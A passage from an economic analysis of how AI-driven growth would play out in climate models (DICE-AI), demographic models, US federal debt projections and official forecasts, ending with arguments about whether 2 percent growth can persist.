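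In the first of Ye and colleagues' two cases, AI resembles earlier information technology. It raises TFP by about 0.27 percent over the decade to 2030, half of Acemoglu's central estimate, and the capital exponent cannot rise above 0.34. Growth in world income per person settles at about 2.1 percent a year; without AI, it falls to 1.8 percent by 2100.

In the second case, AI resembles an industrial revolution. There is little direct evidence for this, so Ye and colleagues looked at how much earlier industrial revolutions raised growth. They cite an estimate that the first multiplied productivity growth in England by 2.5, and they calculate that the second and third roughly doubled the growth of world income per person. They chose settings that multiply growth in 2100 by about 2.3, from 1.8 to 4.1 percent.

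This is fast growth by the definitions in the first section, at about a seventh of the explosive threshold, although they call it explosive. The method also assumes that AI will affect growth about as much as steam or computers did, a comparison that Erdil and Besiroglu reject.

Their test for acceleration requires returns to research (r) and to accumulable inputs (d) to total more than 1. DICE-AI fails this test, so it cannot produce explosive growth for long. In the information-technology case, β is 3.1, based on Bloom's research, which makes r 0.32. Adding the highest possible capital exponent brings the total to 0.66. In the industrial-revolution case, Ye and colleagues assume a β of 2, and the total is at most 0.9 (0.5 plus 0.4). The true totals are lower because doubling the capital in the AI sector does not double AI output. People remain essential in both cases, so growth must eventually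 fall back toward the preset rate.

### How the two cases compare with the SSPs

Growth in the information-technology case is within the range of rates in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5. Growth in the industrial-revolution case is higher than in any of the five pathways.

Income per person grows only modestly faster in DICE-AI's upper case than in SSP5. Ye and colleagues' figures for investment in AI and in cutting emissions imply world output of about $3,400 trillion in 2100, or 25 times its 2020 level. If population grows by about a third, income per person rises roughly 18-fold in 80 years, or 3.7 percent a year. In the OECD's original projections for SSP5, it rose 16-fold over the 90 years from 2010 to 2100, or 3.1 percent a year. A planner who tests policies against SSP5 has therefore covered most of the growth in DICE-AI's upper case, though not its emissions from computing.

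### Emissions, warming and the price of carbon

In the table, "weak policy" means a global carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5 percent a year. The "best tax" is the carbon price that maximizes welfare in the model. Dollar figures are per tonne of CO2, in 2019 prices.

| | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
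| Emissions in 2100, weak policy (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100, weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050, weak policy | $166 | $126 | $396 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2100, weak policy | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |
| Best tax in 2025 | $69 | $53 | $36 |
| Best tax in 2050 | $132 | $105 | $105 |
| Best tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Warming by 2100 with the best tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |

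AI adds 0.1°C of warming in the milder case and 0.8°C in the industrial-revolution case. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds about 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100, and the larger economy adds another 21 billion. The 10 percent saving from AI's useful applications offsets only a fifth of that. To cancel AI's emissions, those applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 90 percent, or by 28 percent in the milder case.

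The social cost of carbon falls in the information-technology case because AI's help with adaptation outweighs the damage from slightly faster growth. In the industrial-revolution case, the social cost rises to more than eight times the no-AI figure by 2100. Damage is a share of output, so a world that produces four times as much loses four times as many dollars to the same warming, and the world in this case is also hotter. In their text, Ye and colleagues give slightly different figures for this case, $425 in 2050 and $4,107 in 2100, which leave out adaptation.

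However, Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage formula is not well suited to warming above 4°C. Under weak policy, the industrial-revolution case passes 4°C before 2100 and eventually reaches 6.9°C. The $4,239 figure is therefore a sign that costs would be very high rather than a usable estimate.

The optimal carbon tax in 2025 is lowest in the case with the fastest growth. This is probably because people there expect to be much richer, so the planner gives their losses less weight, and because AI will shield them from some of the damage. By 2100 the tax is highest in that case. The fast-growing economy has to cut its net emissions to zero, while the one without AI can still release 23 percent of what it would otherwise have emitted. A 2°C limit leaves much less room for delay and raises the social cost of carbon in 2050 to $677 in the industrial-revolution case, compared with $222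 without AI.

Ye and colleagues also compare the climate costs of AI with its benefits, expressing both as permanent changes in consumption. Under weak policy, the information-technology case brings a gain of 7.6 percent and a climate cost of 1.6 percent, which cancels about a fifth of the gain. The industrial-revolution case brings a gain of 87 percent and a climate cost of 23 percent, which cancels about a quarter. With the best tax, climate costs cancel 3.6 percent of the gain in the first case and 1.1 percent in the second. With a 2°C limit, they cancel 10.6 and 3.0 percent, respectively.

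These shares depend heavily on the damage formula. Under an alternative formula, in which warming slows growth instead of directly reducing each year's output, climate costs under weak policy cancel 45 percent of the gain in the industrial-revolution case. They cancel 106 percent in the information-technology case, so AI leaves the world worse off.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They expect people to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more, so the larger economy would outweigh any savings. Results from DICE-AI support this argument if climate policy stays weak. They weigh against it if there is a worldwide carbon tax, because the extra warming then lowers consumption by only about 1 percent even in the industrial-revolution case. That result optimistically assumes that every country takes part and that clean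 technology can replace all fossil fuels at a known price.

DICE-AI arguably overestimates the future cost of replacing the last fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that this cost falls by 1 percent a year until 2050 and by 0.1 percent a year after that. Ye and colleagues use DICE's formula for the cost of cutting emissions. In their industrial-revolution case, AI more than doubles economic growth, partly by speeding up research, but does not make clean energy cheaper.

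### What 30 percent growth would do to the model

Neither case tests explosive growth. The model starts in 2020 with world output of $135 trillion and a capital stock of $295 trillion, a tenth of which wears out each year. If output grew 30 percent a year for 20 years, it would end up about 190 times as large.

For capital to keep pace with output, people would have to add 30 percent to it every year and replace another 10 percent. In the first year that would cost $118 trillion, or 87 percent of world output. If they invested a quarter of output instead, capital would rise 54-fold over the 20 years. With a constant workforce, TFP would then have to rise 57-fold, or about 22 percent a year, to make up the difference.

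The equation for TFP could not produce this growth. With β at 2, a 57-fold rise in TFP makes each unit of AI output about 3,300 times less effective at raising TFP further, so AI output would have to grow by about 50 percent a year just to keep TFP growth constant. The AI sector's share of workers is fixed and its capital exponent is only 0.34, so its capital would have to more than triple every year unless the sector's technology, which the modelers set in advance, improved much faster than they assume. At that rate, AI capital would exceed the world's annual output by the sixth year.

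Emissions in DICE-AI are proportional to capital. If the growth happened anyway, carbon per dollar of capital fell by 1.5 percent a year (DICE's initial rate for carbon per dollar of output), and AI saved the full 10 percent, annual emissions would rise about 36-fold over the two decades, from roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 now to more than 1,400 billion. Cumulative emissions over that period would be nearly 7,000 billion tonnes. If about two-thirds of that stayed in the air, the planet would eventually warm by 5 to 6°C. Eight more years at the final rate would bring cumulative emissions to a level at which Barrage and Nordhaus found that their carbon equations match full carbon-cycle models poorly.

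At 5.5°C of warming, the damage formula removes about 10 percent of output, which would leave the economy around 170 times its original size. It removes all output only at 17°C.

The emissions figure is no more believable. DICE-AI has no separate energy sector, so fuel never becomes scarce or expensive, however much people burn. By the end of such a boom, more than four-fifths of all capital would be less than five years old, and companies could have built it with the cleanest equipment available. Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of eliminating net emissions at 11 percent of output in 2020, falling to about 8 percent after 20 years. A world 190 times richer could easily afford that. The obstacle would be speed, because in their model policy can raise the share of emissions avoided by at most 12 percentage points every five years, while output would nearly quadruple in the same time.

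Emissions during explosive growth could therefore be many times today's level or close to zero, depending mostly on what powers the new machines. DICE-AI cannot determine which, because its carbon intensity follows a path designed for an economy growing by a few percent a year.

### A demographic model with faster automation

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) starts from population instead of climate. Its model divides the world into 17 regions and follows people of every age from birth to 100 as they work, save, pay taxes and draw pensions. Capital moves freely to the regions with the highest returns, while workers mostly stay where they are.

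Every year, each region chooses between its 2017 production method and a newer one that uses more capital and less labor. It switches only if the new method would produce more. Regions with high wages gain the most from saving labor, so they tend to switch first.

The AI cases speed up the rise in capital's share of income. In the baseline, that share in the United States rises from 34 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2050, continuing the recent trend. In the "accelerated" case it rises about four times as fast, to 44 percent, and in the "transformative" case about ten times as fast, to 60 percent. The share stays constant after 2050 in all three cases. These multiples apply to the rise in capital's share, not to economic growth. Total factor productivity follows the same path in every case, which Benzell and colleagues chose so that baseline output would match projections by Müller and colleagues.

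The table uses the United Nations' 2024 population projections. Output is in trillions of 2017 dollars.

| | Baseline | Accelerated | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output in 2050 | 322 | 323 | 328 |
| World output in 2100 | 768 | 816 | 942 |
| US share of world output in 2100 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| China's share in 2100 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa's share in 2100 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
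| Year China switches to the new method | 2024 | 2037 | 2042 |

Transformative automation makes the world economy only 2 percent larger than the baseline in 2050 and 23 percent larger in 2100. Average growth between 2017 and 2100 rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 percent a year. In the United States, output grows about 4.7 percent a year until 2050, when it is 90 percent above the baseline.

The gap arises because most of the American gain comes from capital that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Benzell and colleagues use an estimate from French factories that a 1-point rise in capital's share raises productivity by 0.3 percent if inputs do not change. A 26-point rise would therefore directly raise productivity by only about 8 percent. The rest of the American boom depends on extra machines, which the world as a whole cannot import and must save for over decades. Competition for savings raises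 the world's real return on capital in 2050 from 2.8 to 7.4 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect this effect to appear in bond markets before a boom.

Poor regions lose in this model. India, Sub-Saharan Africa and several others do not adopt the new method this century because their labor is too cheap. Because capital moves to richer countries, Sub-Saharan Africa's output in 2100 is $23 trillion, compared with $29.8 trillion in the baseline. China's output is 17 percent below the baseline in 2050 but 39 percent above it in 2100.

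This prediction depends on treating AI as expensive equipment that a whole region either adopts or rejects. A company in Nairobi can subscribe to an AI service without rebuilding Kenya's economy around it, but the model doesn't include that option. The finding that capital will flow toward automated economies is more robust than the finding that poor countries will not automate at all.

Assumptions about births matter about as much as assumptions about AI. The UN's 2024 projections have far fewer Chinese births than its 2017 projections, and using them instead lowers China's share of world output in 2100 from 25.6 to 14.9 percent. If fertility everywhere is half a child per woman lower than the UN expects, world output in 2100 is 32 percent lower, a larger change than the gain from transformative AI. With no immigration after 2025, the US share of world output falls to 9.2 percent.

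Population matters this much relative to AI only because the model limits what AI can do. Workers still receive 40 percent of American income in the transformative case, and AI never speeds up research. If machines could replace workers completely, a shortage of births would matter much less for output.

The same shift away from wages affects public finances. In the transformative case, the average American tax burden in 2100 falls from 47 to 26 percent of income, but the payroll tax needed for pensions rises from 28 to 37.5 percent of covered wages. Benzell and colleagues conclude that governments would have to pay for pensions by taxing consumption or capital instead.

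## Budget scenarios with faster growth from AI

The Irish Times reported in 2025 that the White House economic team expected deregulation and AI to bring higher growth and falling debt. Two studies from July 2026 test that expectation against CBO's budget projections, over 10 and 30 years. Both find that growth from AI would help the budget but probably not repair it. Neither study considers growth near double digits, but the same arithmetic applies at much higher growth rates.

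### The debt equation

Economists usually measure government debt as a share of GDP, and one equation describes how it changes:

d₁ = d₀ × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

Here d₀ is this year's debt and d₁ is next year's. The primary deficit, p, is next year's deficit before interest payments. All three are shares of GDP. The variable r is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of GDP. Both rates include inflation.

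CBO puts debt at 100.6 percent of GDP in 2026 and the primary deficit at 2.3 percent in 2027. Its dollar figures imply an interest rate of about 3.45 percent and GDP growth of about 4.4 percent. The equation gives 100.6 × 1.0345 / 1.044 + 2.3, or 102.0 percent. CBO's figure for 2027 is 102.1 percent, because the government also borrows small amounts that do not count toward the deficit.

In that year GDP grows faster than interest accumulates, so the old debt shrinks relative to the economy and the primary deficit causes all of the increase. This later reverses, with CBO expecting the average interest rate to reach 4.2 percent by 2056, according to the Peterson Foundation, while GDP grows by about 3.7 percent a year in current dollars. Debt would then rise relative to GDP even with no primary deficit. The gap between the two rates adds more to the debt when the debt is larger, as the Center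 for American Progress points out. A half-point gap adds about 0.5 percent of GDP a year when debt equals GDP, and about 0.8 percent when debt is 175 percent of GDP.

Faster growth raises g, which lowers the debt ratio. But it can also change r and p, and most of the disagreement about AI and the budget is over how large those changes would be.

### Four scenarios to 2056

Dynan and colleagues add 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year to CBO's projected TFP growth and vary who gains. They attach no probabilities to the results. The table shows CBO's baseline debt minus their estimated reductions.

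| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | – | – | – | – | 175% |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136% |
| Higher inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
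| Gains to capital | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Higher inequality improves the budget because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. Job losses make no difference to debt, even though AI keeps about 3 million people out of work or out of the labor force at any time. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output by working longer or becoming more skilled. Otherwise, GDP would be lower and debt higher.

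When the gains go to capital, growth rises twice as much but debt falls no further, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that owners would pay about 10 percent on new investments that only just cover their costs. On existing assets and unusually high profits, they would pay about 28 percent, from a 21 percent corporate tax and an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent on what is left. The estimate assumes that AI's capital income is split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average rate of 19 percent, lowered to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains, the same growth would cut debt by 94 percent of GDP, to below today's level.

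The even split between the two kinds of capital income is a guess. If a few companies dominated AI and earned very high profits, much more of the income would be taxed at the 28 percent rate, which is above the average rate for the richest fifth.

### Spending that lags behind the economy

In the scenario with shared gains, debt is lower than in the baseline by 39 percent of GDP. Of those 39 percentage points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from higher tax revenue.

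Faster growth lowers total Social Security benefits relative to GDP without a vote in Congress, because the program ties a new retiree's benefit to wages but afterward raises it only with prices. If real wages grow by 1.5 percent a year, someone who has been retired for 20 years receives about 74 percent as much as a new retiree with a similar career, compared with about 67 percent if wages grow by 2 percent.

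Other savings depend on how CBO projects spending. In its scenarios for faster growth, CBO holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years and then assumes it rises with GDP per person. Medicaid spending falls further behind because fewer people are poor enough to qualify. Dynan and colleagues also assume that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defense, rises only with inflation for the first decade. It falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056, compared with 4.0 percent in CBO's scenarios.

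Dynan and colleagues call this improvement "at least partly illusory". Congress has spent more as the country got richer, so nondefense discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defense spending has shown none for three. If Congress kept all spending except interest in line with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would still reach about 166 percent of GDP. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the Social Security savings follow from existing law. The savings on discretionary spending are much less certain, since Congress would have to keep choosing them every year.

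Faster growth makes the deficit worse in one model. In the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), the 2035 deficit is 7.9 percent of GDP if productivity grows 2.7 percent a year, compared with 7.2 percent if it grows 1.8 percent a year. The model assumes that AI does little for productivity in health care, so care gets more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. National health spending reaches 21.7 percent of GDP instead of 21 percent, and the government pays about half of it. The real interest rate on government debt also rises by half a percentage point.

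With debt at about 120 percent of GDP, those two effects would cost roughly 1 percent of GDP, more than the whole increase in the deficit. The model therefore seems to include only small savings in the rest of the budget, where Dynan and colleagues find most of their savings. The assumption about health care is also questionable, because administration makes up a quarter of health costs and is the kind of office work that AI can do.

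### Would interest rates rise too?

CBO assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does. Dynan and colleagues find that without that increase in rates, debt in the shared-gains scenario would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP after 30 years. They think foreign investors might send money to a booming US economy and hold rates down, or continued spending on data centers and power plants might push rates up.

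Germany's state development bank, KfW (2026), cites research by Kung and colleagues in which growth from AI makes government debt more sustainable and lowers the interest rate on it. Repayment of a Treasury bond depends on the government's future finances, so lenders may accept a lower rate when those finances look better. By contrast, in the demographic model from the previous section, automation raises returns on capital worldwide because regions compete for savings.

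The 2025 tax and spending law shows that higher interest costs can outweigh the budget gains from faster growth. The think tank AEI reports that the law's boost to growth should reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, while higher interest rates should add $405 billion. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the law also adds heavily to government borrowing, which itself pushes up rates.

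### The Brookings study

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), covers only the next ten years but includes more of AI's side effects. It models a broad rise in productivity, a version that disrupts the labor market, a version that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three.

A "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity would lower the annual deficit to about 2 percent of GDP by 2036, from the 6.7 percent that CBO projects. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. That is about 4.7 percent of CBO's projected GDP for 2036, so the figure appears to cover a single year rather than ten.

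More than half of it could disappear. Bove gives several of the estimates behind this:

- People live longer, so there are 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, drawing Social Security and Medicare.
- Participation in the labor force falls by 3 percent, or about 6 million people, many of whom need income support.
- Higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
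- An AI arms race adds more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade.

Income also shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital. The amounts for interest and defense are small next to a loss of more than $1.1 trillion a year, so most of the loss must come from longer lives, fewer workers and the shift to capital. The interest estimate looks especially low. On the $56 trillion of debt that CBO projects for 2036, an extra $60 billion in interest implies a rate increase of only about 0.1 percentage points. A one-point increase would cost about $560 billion, though some of that may already be part of the 2 percent deficit.

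*The fiscal frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) estimated that AI could leave the 2044 deficit anywhere from about 1 percent of GDP higher to 1.5 percent lower. The forecast has changed a lot since then. In both that paper and the 2026 model, the deficit depends on how people live and work as well as on output, but in the 2026 model GDP growth has by far the largest effect.

A government can run a deficit and still keep its debt stable as a share of GDP. By the debt equation, this happens when the total deficit, also as a share of GDP, equals d × g / (1 + g), where d is the debt share and g is GDP growth in current dollars. If debt is 110 percent of GDP and growth is 4.8 percent, one point faster than CBO expects, the stabilizing deficit is about 5 percent of GDP. A deficit of 2 percent would therefore bring the debt share down quickly. If side effects offset somewhat more than half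 the saving, the deficit would be around 4.5 to 5 percent of GDP, and the debt share would roughly hold steady.

Other estimates are also modest. The magazine Reason (2026) calculates that one extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would add $834 billion in revenue in 2036, a fifth of the deficit it expects under current policies. The OECD told Reuters, in a story carried by The Financial Express, that if AI caused a productivity surge and also raised employment, its members' debt in 2036 would be lower by 10 percent of GDP than without the surge. Their debt would still rise from about 110 to 140 percent of GDP.

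### How much growth would stabilize debt?

The remaining figures in this section are illustrative calculations with the debt equation, not projections from CBO or either study. They use an interest rate of 3.7 percent, inflation of 2 percent and a primary deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP. With real growth of 1.8 percent a year, these inputs reproduce CBO's projection that debt will reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036.

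The table gives the extra growth needed to keep debt near its 2026 level. The last row doubles Dynan and colleagues' result for shared gains, so it covers 30 years and is approximate.

| Taxes and spending | Interest rates | Extra growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with GDP | Do not change | 2 points |
| Keep pace with GDP | Rise half as much as growth | 4 points |
| Keep pace with GDP | Rise as much as growth | No amount is enough |
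| Spending lags behind GDP | Rise about as much as TFP growth | 1 point |

The third row follows from the equation. If r and g rise together, the ratio (1 + r) / (1 + g) hardly changes, and the primary deficit keeps adding to the debt. No rate of growth will get a country in that position out of debt unless its taxes rise or its spending falls relative to GDP.

### Debt at double-digit growth

The next table shows debt as a percentage of GDP after ten years of faster growth, starting from 100.6 percent. In the last two columns, interest rates rise by as many percentage points as real growth does. In the second-to-last column, the average rate on the debt closes a fifth of its remaining gap with the new, higher rate each year, as the government replaces maturing bonds. In the last column, the higher rate applies to all the debt immediately.

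| Real growth per year | Rates unchanged | Rates rise gradually | Rates rise at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 120% | 120% | 120% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% | 119% |
| 15% | 42% | 83% | 118% |
| 30% | 17% | 59% | 116% |

If interest rates stayed at 3.7 percent, double-digit growth would solve the debt problem within a decade, but savers would have little reason to lend at that rate in such an economy. The gradual column is more realistic. Most of its improvement comes at the expense of people who bought long-term bonds before the boom and are stuck with low rates, so the improvement stops once those bonds mature. At 10 percent growth, debt falls to 91 percent of GDP after five years and then starts rising again.

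Interest rates could also rise by more than the growth rate does. If they rose all at once by one and a half times the increase in growth, debt would reach about 165 percent of GDP after ten years of 10 percent growth.

All these cases hold the primary deficit at 2.1 percent of GDP, which may be their least realistic assumption. After a decade of 10 percent growth, GDP would be about 2.2 times as large as CBO projects for 2036. If all the extra income went to capital and the government collected 15 percent of it, the rate Dynan and colleagues use, revenue would be 16.3 percent of GDP instead of 17.8 percent, but twice as large in dollars.

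If Congress kept spending before interest at the dollar amounts CBO projects, that spending would equal about 9 percent of the much larger GDP, leaving a primary surplus of about 7 percent. If spending grew as fast as GDP instead, there would be a primary deficit of 3.5 percent. How Congress used the new wealth would therefore affect the debt more than the low tax rate on capital would.

### Budget rules that would stop working

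Economic growth raises less revenue when labor's share of income falls. CBO's figures for 2026 imply that payroll taxes raise about 14 cents for each dollar of wages, and workers pay income tax as well. The corporate income tax raises about 12 cents for each dollar of domestic profits.

TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarizes estimates by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab. Under rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion higher than in CBO's baseline, a gain of 3.3 percent. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

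Payroll taxes are the most exposed to a fall in labor's share of income, which drops by about a quarter in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If wages fell by the same proportion relative to GDP, payroll taxes would drop from 5.7 to 4.3 percent of GDP. Because GDP would be 32 percent higher than without AI, these taxes would raise about the same number of dollars, and Social Security would gain almost nothing from the faster growth.

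In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, where machines can do all work, wages fall by about 85 percent. A fall of that size would cut payroll tax revenue in CBO's figures for 2026 from $1.8 trillion to about $270 billion, far below the $1.7 trillion cost of Social Security benefits.

Large changes in wages would also create large gaps between the benefits of retirees with similar careers, because a new retiree's benefit follows wages and an existing one follows prices. If real wages grew by 10 percent a year, someone who had been retired for 20 years would receive 15 percent as much as a new retiree. If wages collapsed, new retirees would eventually get far less than people who had retired earlier.

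Income tax brackets are another problem, because most rise only with inflation and some don't rise at all. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, average real income would be nearly seven times as high. If workers shared in that growth, families with ordinary incomes would pay tax rates meant for the rich, and few people would have incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid.

Limits on deficits would also lose their usual meaning. At 10 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation, a government could run a deficit of nearly 11 percent of GDP every year and keep its debt at 100 percent of GDP. A deficit ceiling of 3 percent, like the European Union's, would force it to reduce its debt rapidly relative to GDP.

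If most of the new income from AI went to capital, Social Security could be legally required to cut benefits even while the Treasury ran a large surplus. By law, Social Security pays benefits from its own trust funds, which Bove reports are on course to run out in 2032, and it cannot draw freely on other taxes.

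## Why official projections leave explosive growth out

Dynan and colleagues stop at one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, and the CBO scenarios they build on stop at half of that. Official projections elsewhere are just as cautious, even where officials expect a great deal from AI. The first chapter of the Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026) is about AI, which the Treasury calls "a defining influence on the economy over the next 40 years". It projects growth of 2 percent a year over those 40 years, down from 3 percent over the previous 40. Britain's newest 50-year scenarios, in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), start from growth of about 1.5 percent. (The OBR is the Office for Budget Responsibility.)

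The table gives the highest growth rate in each of the main projections and studies. They cover different places and periods, and some measure income per person, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Projection or study | Type | Highest growth rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, higher productivity | Official | About 1.9% | UK GDP, 50 years |
| Australian Treasury, central path | Official | 2.0% | Australian GDP to 2066 |
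| CBO, faster TFP growth | Official | About 2.2% | US GDP, 30 years |
| Social Security trustees, low-cost set | Official | 2.5% | US GDP, 2035–2100 |
| White House | Official | 3.0% | US GDP, 11 years |
| SSP5, original OECD version | Climate research | 3.1% | World income per person, 2010–2100 |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to capital | Academic | About 2.7% | US GDP, 30 years |
| Ye and colleagues, industrial-revolution case | Academic | 4.1% | World income per person in 2100 |
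| RFF panel, 99th percentile | Academic | 4.4% | OECD income per person, 2020–2300 |
| Benzell and colleagues, transformative case | Academic | 4.7% | US GDP to 2050 |
| Surveyed economists, rapid AI, 90th percentile | Academic | 7.0% | US GDP, 2045–49 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI company | 15.4% | US GDP, year to early 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Academic | 18% | Total output |
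| O'Neill and colleagues, intelligence explosion | Academic | 30% | World GDP after 2026 |
| *GATE* | Research group | About 60% | World output during automation |
| Roodman | Grantmaker's study | No limit | World output by 2047 |

Official growth projections reach about 3 percent. Academic models that include AI but assume people are still needed for much of the work reach 4 or 5 percent. Growth reaches double digits only in models where machines quickly take over a large share of all work.

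### Aiming at the middle

CBO (2026) gave the simplest reason for leaving out extreme growth in January, when it wrote that it aims for forecasts that "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law".

Even a forecaster who took explosive growth seriously would barely change a projection of the middle outcome. Suppose CBO gave explosive growth a 10 percent chance over the next decade. The middle outcome would then be at about the 56th percentile of the outcomes without explosive growth. Based on CBO's published range for ten-year growth, that would raise projected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

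Agencies aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, which is enough to justify the baseline. But that aim doesn't explain why their upper scenarios are so low, since agencies publish those to show outcomes away from the middle. The phrase "under current law" doesn't explain it either, because it concerns only taxes and spending.

### Productivity growth as an input

Official modelers mostly choose a rate of productivity growth by looking at past rates. CBO starts from a 25-year average, and the SSP teams set the growth of the technological frontier for each pathway. The OBR's summary of its methods lists labor productivity growth as an "OBR assumption".

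The British assumption includes some effect from AI. The OBR expects the fading damage from Brexit and the growing effect of AI to together raise TFP growth only from 0.8 to 1 percent a year over ten years. IIASA's list of what the 2025 update of the SSPs takes into account includes better migration modeling and recent events such as the pandemic, but not AI.

Growth set this way can never accelerate by itself, but forecasters choose the rate, and the equations allow a higher one. The OBR cites estimates that AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, twice the gap between its baseline and its higher-productivity scenario.

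The gap is small because the OBR bases its scenarios on past eras. In the higher scenario, TFP grows by 1.3 percent a year, about the British average in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. In the lower one, it grows by 0.2 percent a year, as it has since 2009. By 2075 the economy is 17 percent larger than in the baseline in the higher scenario and 35 percent smaller in the lower one. The OBR could have picked a faster era, such as 1946 to 1973, when output per hour grew by 3¾ percent a year. Even in the higher scenario, someone born in 1991 would see slightly less growth in GDP per person over their lifetime than someone born in 1961.

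Official projections have a technical reason to stay close to past growth rates. A budget or climate model built for slow growth gives meaningless results at 30 percent growth, as the attempt to push DICE-AI that far showed. This is a good reason not to use CBO's model for 30 percent growth, but it is also an argument for building a different model that can handle it.

### 150 years at about 2 percent

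The best evidence for steady growth is how long it has lasted. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, puts growth in US GDP per person at about 1.9 percent a year since 1870. Average income rose about 18-fold over that time. The rate held through two world wars and the Great Depression. More importantly, it also held through the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer, which seemed at least as important at the time as AI does now.

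Anyone who expects AI to raise the growth rate has to explain why earlier inventions did not. Each may have only replaced an older source of growth that was running out, and Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may do the same. In that case, a study that adds AI's savings on each task to the usual 2 percent growth would count part of that 2 percent twice.

The rule of succession gives a rough guide to how much confidence 150 years of data can support. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it for cases where nothing is known except a run of past results. After n periods without a break in a pattern, it puts the chance of a break in the next period at 1/(n+2). After fifteen decades of steady growth, the chance of a break is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent, in the next decade, and the chance of at least one break in the next seven decades is about 30 percent.

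Those figures are not forecasts of explosive growth, since a break could just as well be a slump or a modest speedup. The rule also ignores everything economists know about why growth has been steady. But the figures show that the record can't justify a probability near zero without some theory of what produced it. The main theoretical question here is whether AI differs from earlier machines by replacing labor in general, as Erdil and Besiroglu maintain.

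Steady long-run growth is also partly an American pattern. British output per hour has grown at very different rates in different eras, from slightly below zero in the late eighteenth century to 3¾ percent in the postwar decades, according to the OBR. Starting in 1870 also makes growth look steadier, because growth in the leading economies had already sped up by then.

### Steady growth cannot last forever either

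Holden Karnofsky, the other party to Caplan's bet, attacked the idea that steady growth is the safe assumption. In 2021, Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, worked out what 2 percent a year would lead to:

- The world economy would double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
- Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without traveling faster than light.
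- Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's entire world economy.

Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year is a brief phase, only a couple of centuries old, that must end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that soon reaches its own limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years. He wants some people to keep planning for business as usual, but thinks almost all news and analysis already assumes it.

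The arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence about this century. Growth of 2 percent a year makes the economy only a little over four times as large by 2100, far below any cosmic limit. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in a given century would be about 1.2 percent. Tighter limits don't change this much. Energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and output might keep growing after energy use had leveled off.

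In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky imagines readers responding, "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" He replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. From that viewpoint, modern growth has only just begun. But a pension actuary works on a 75-year horizon, and taking the longer view does not make a break in the growth trend within those 75 years any more likely.

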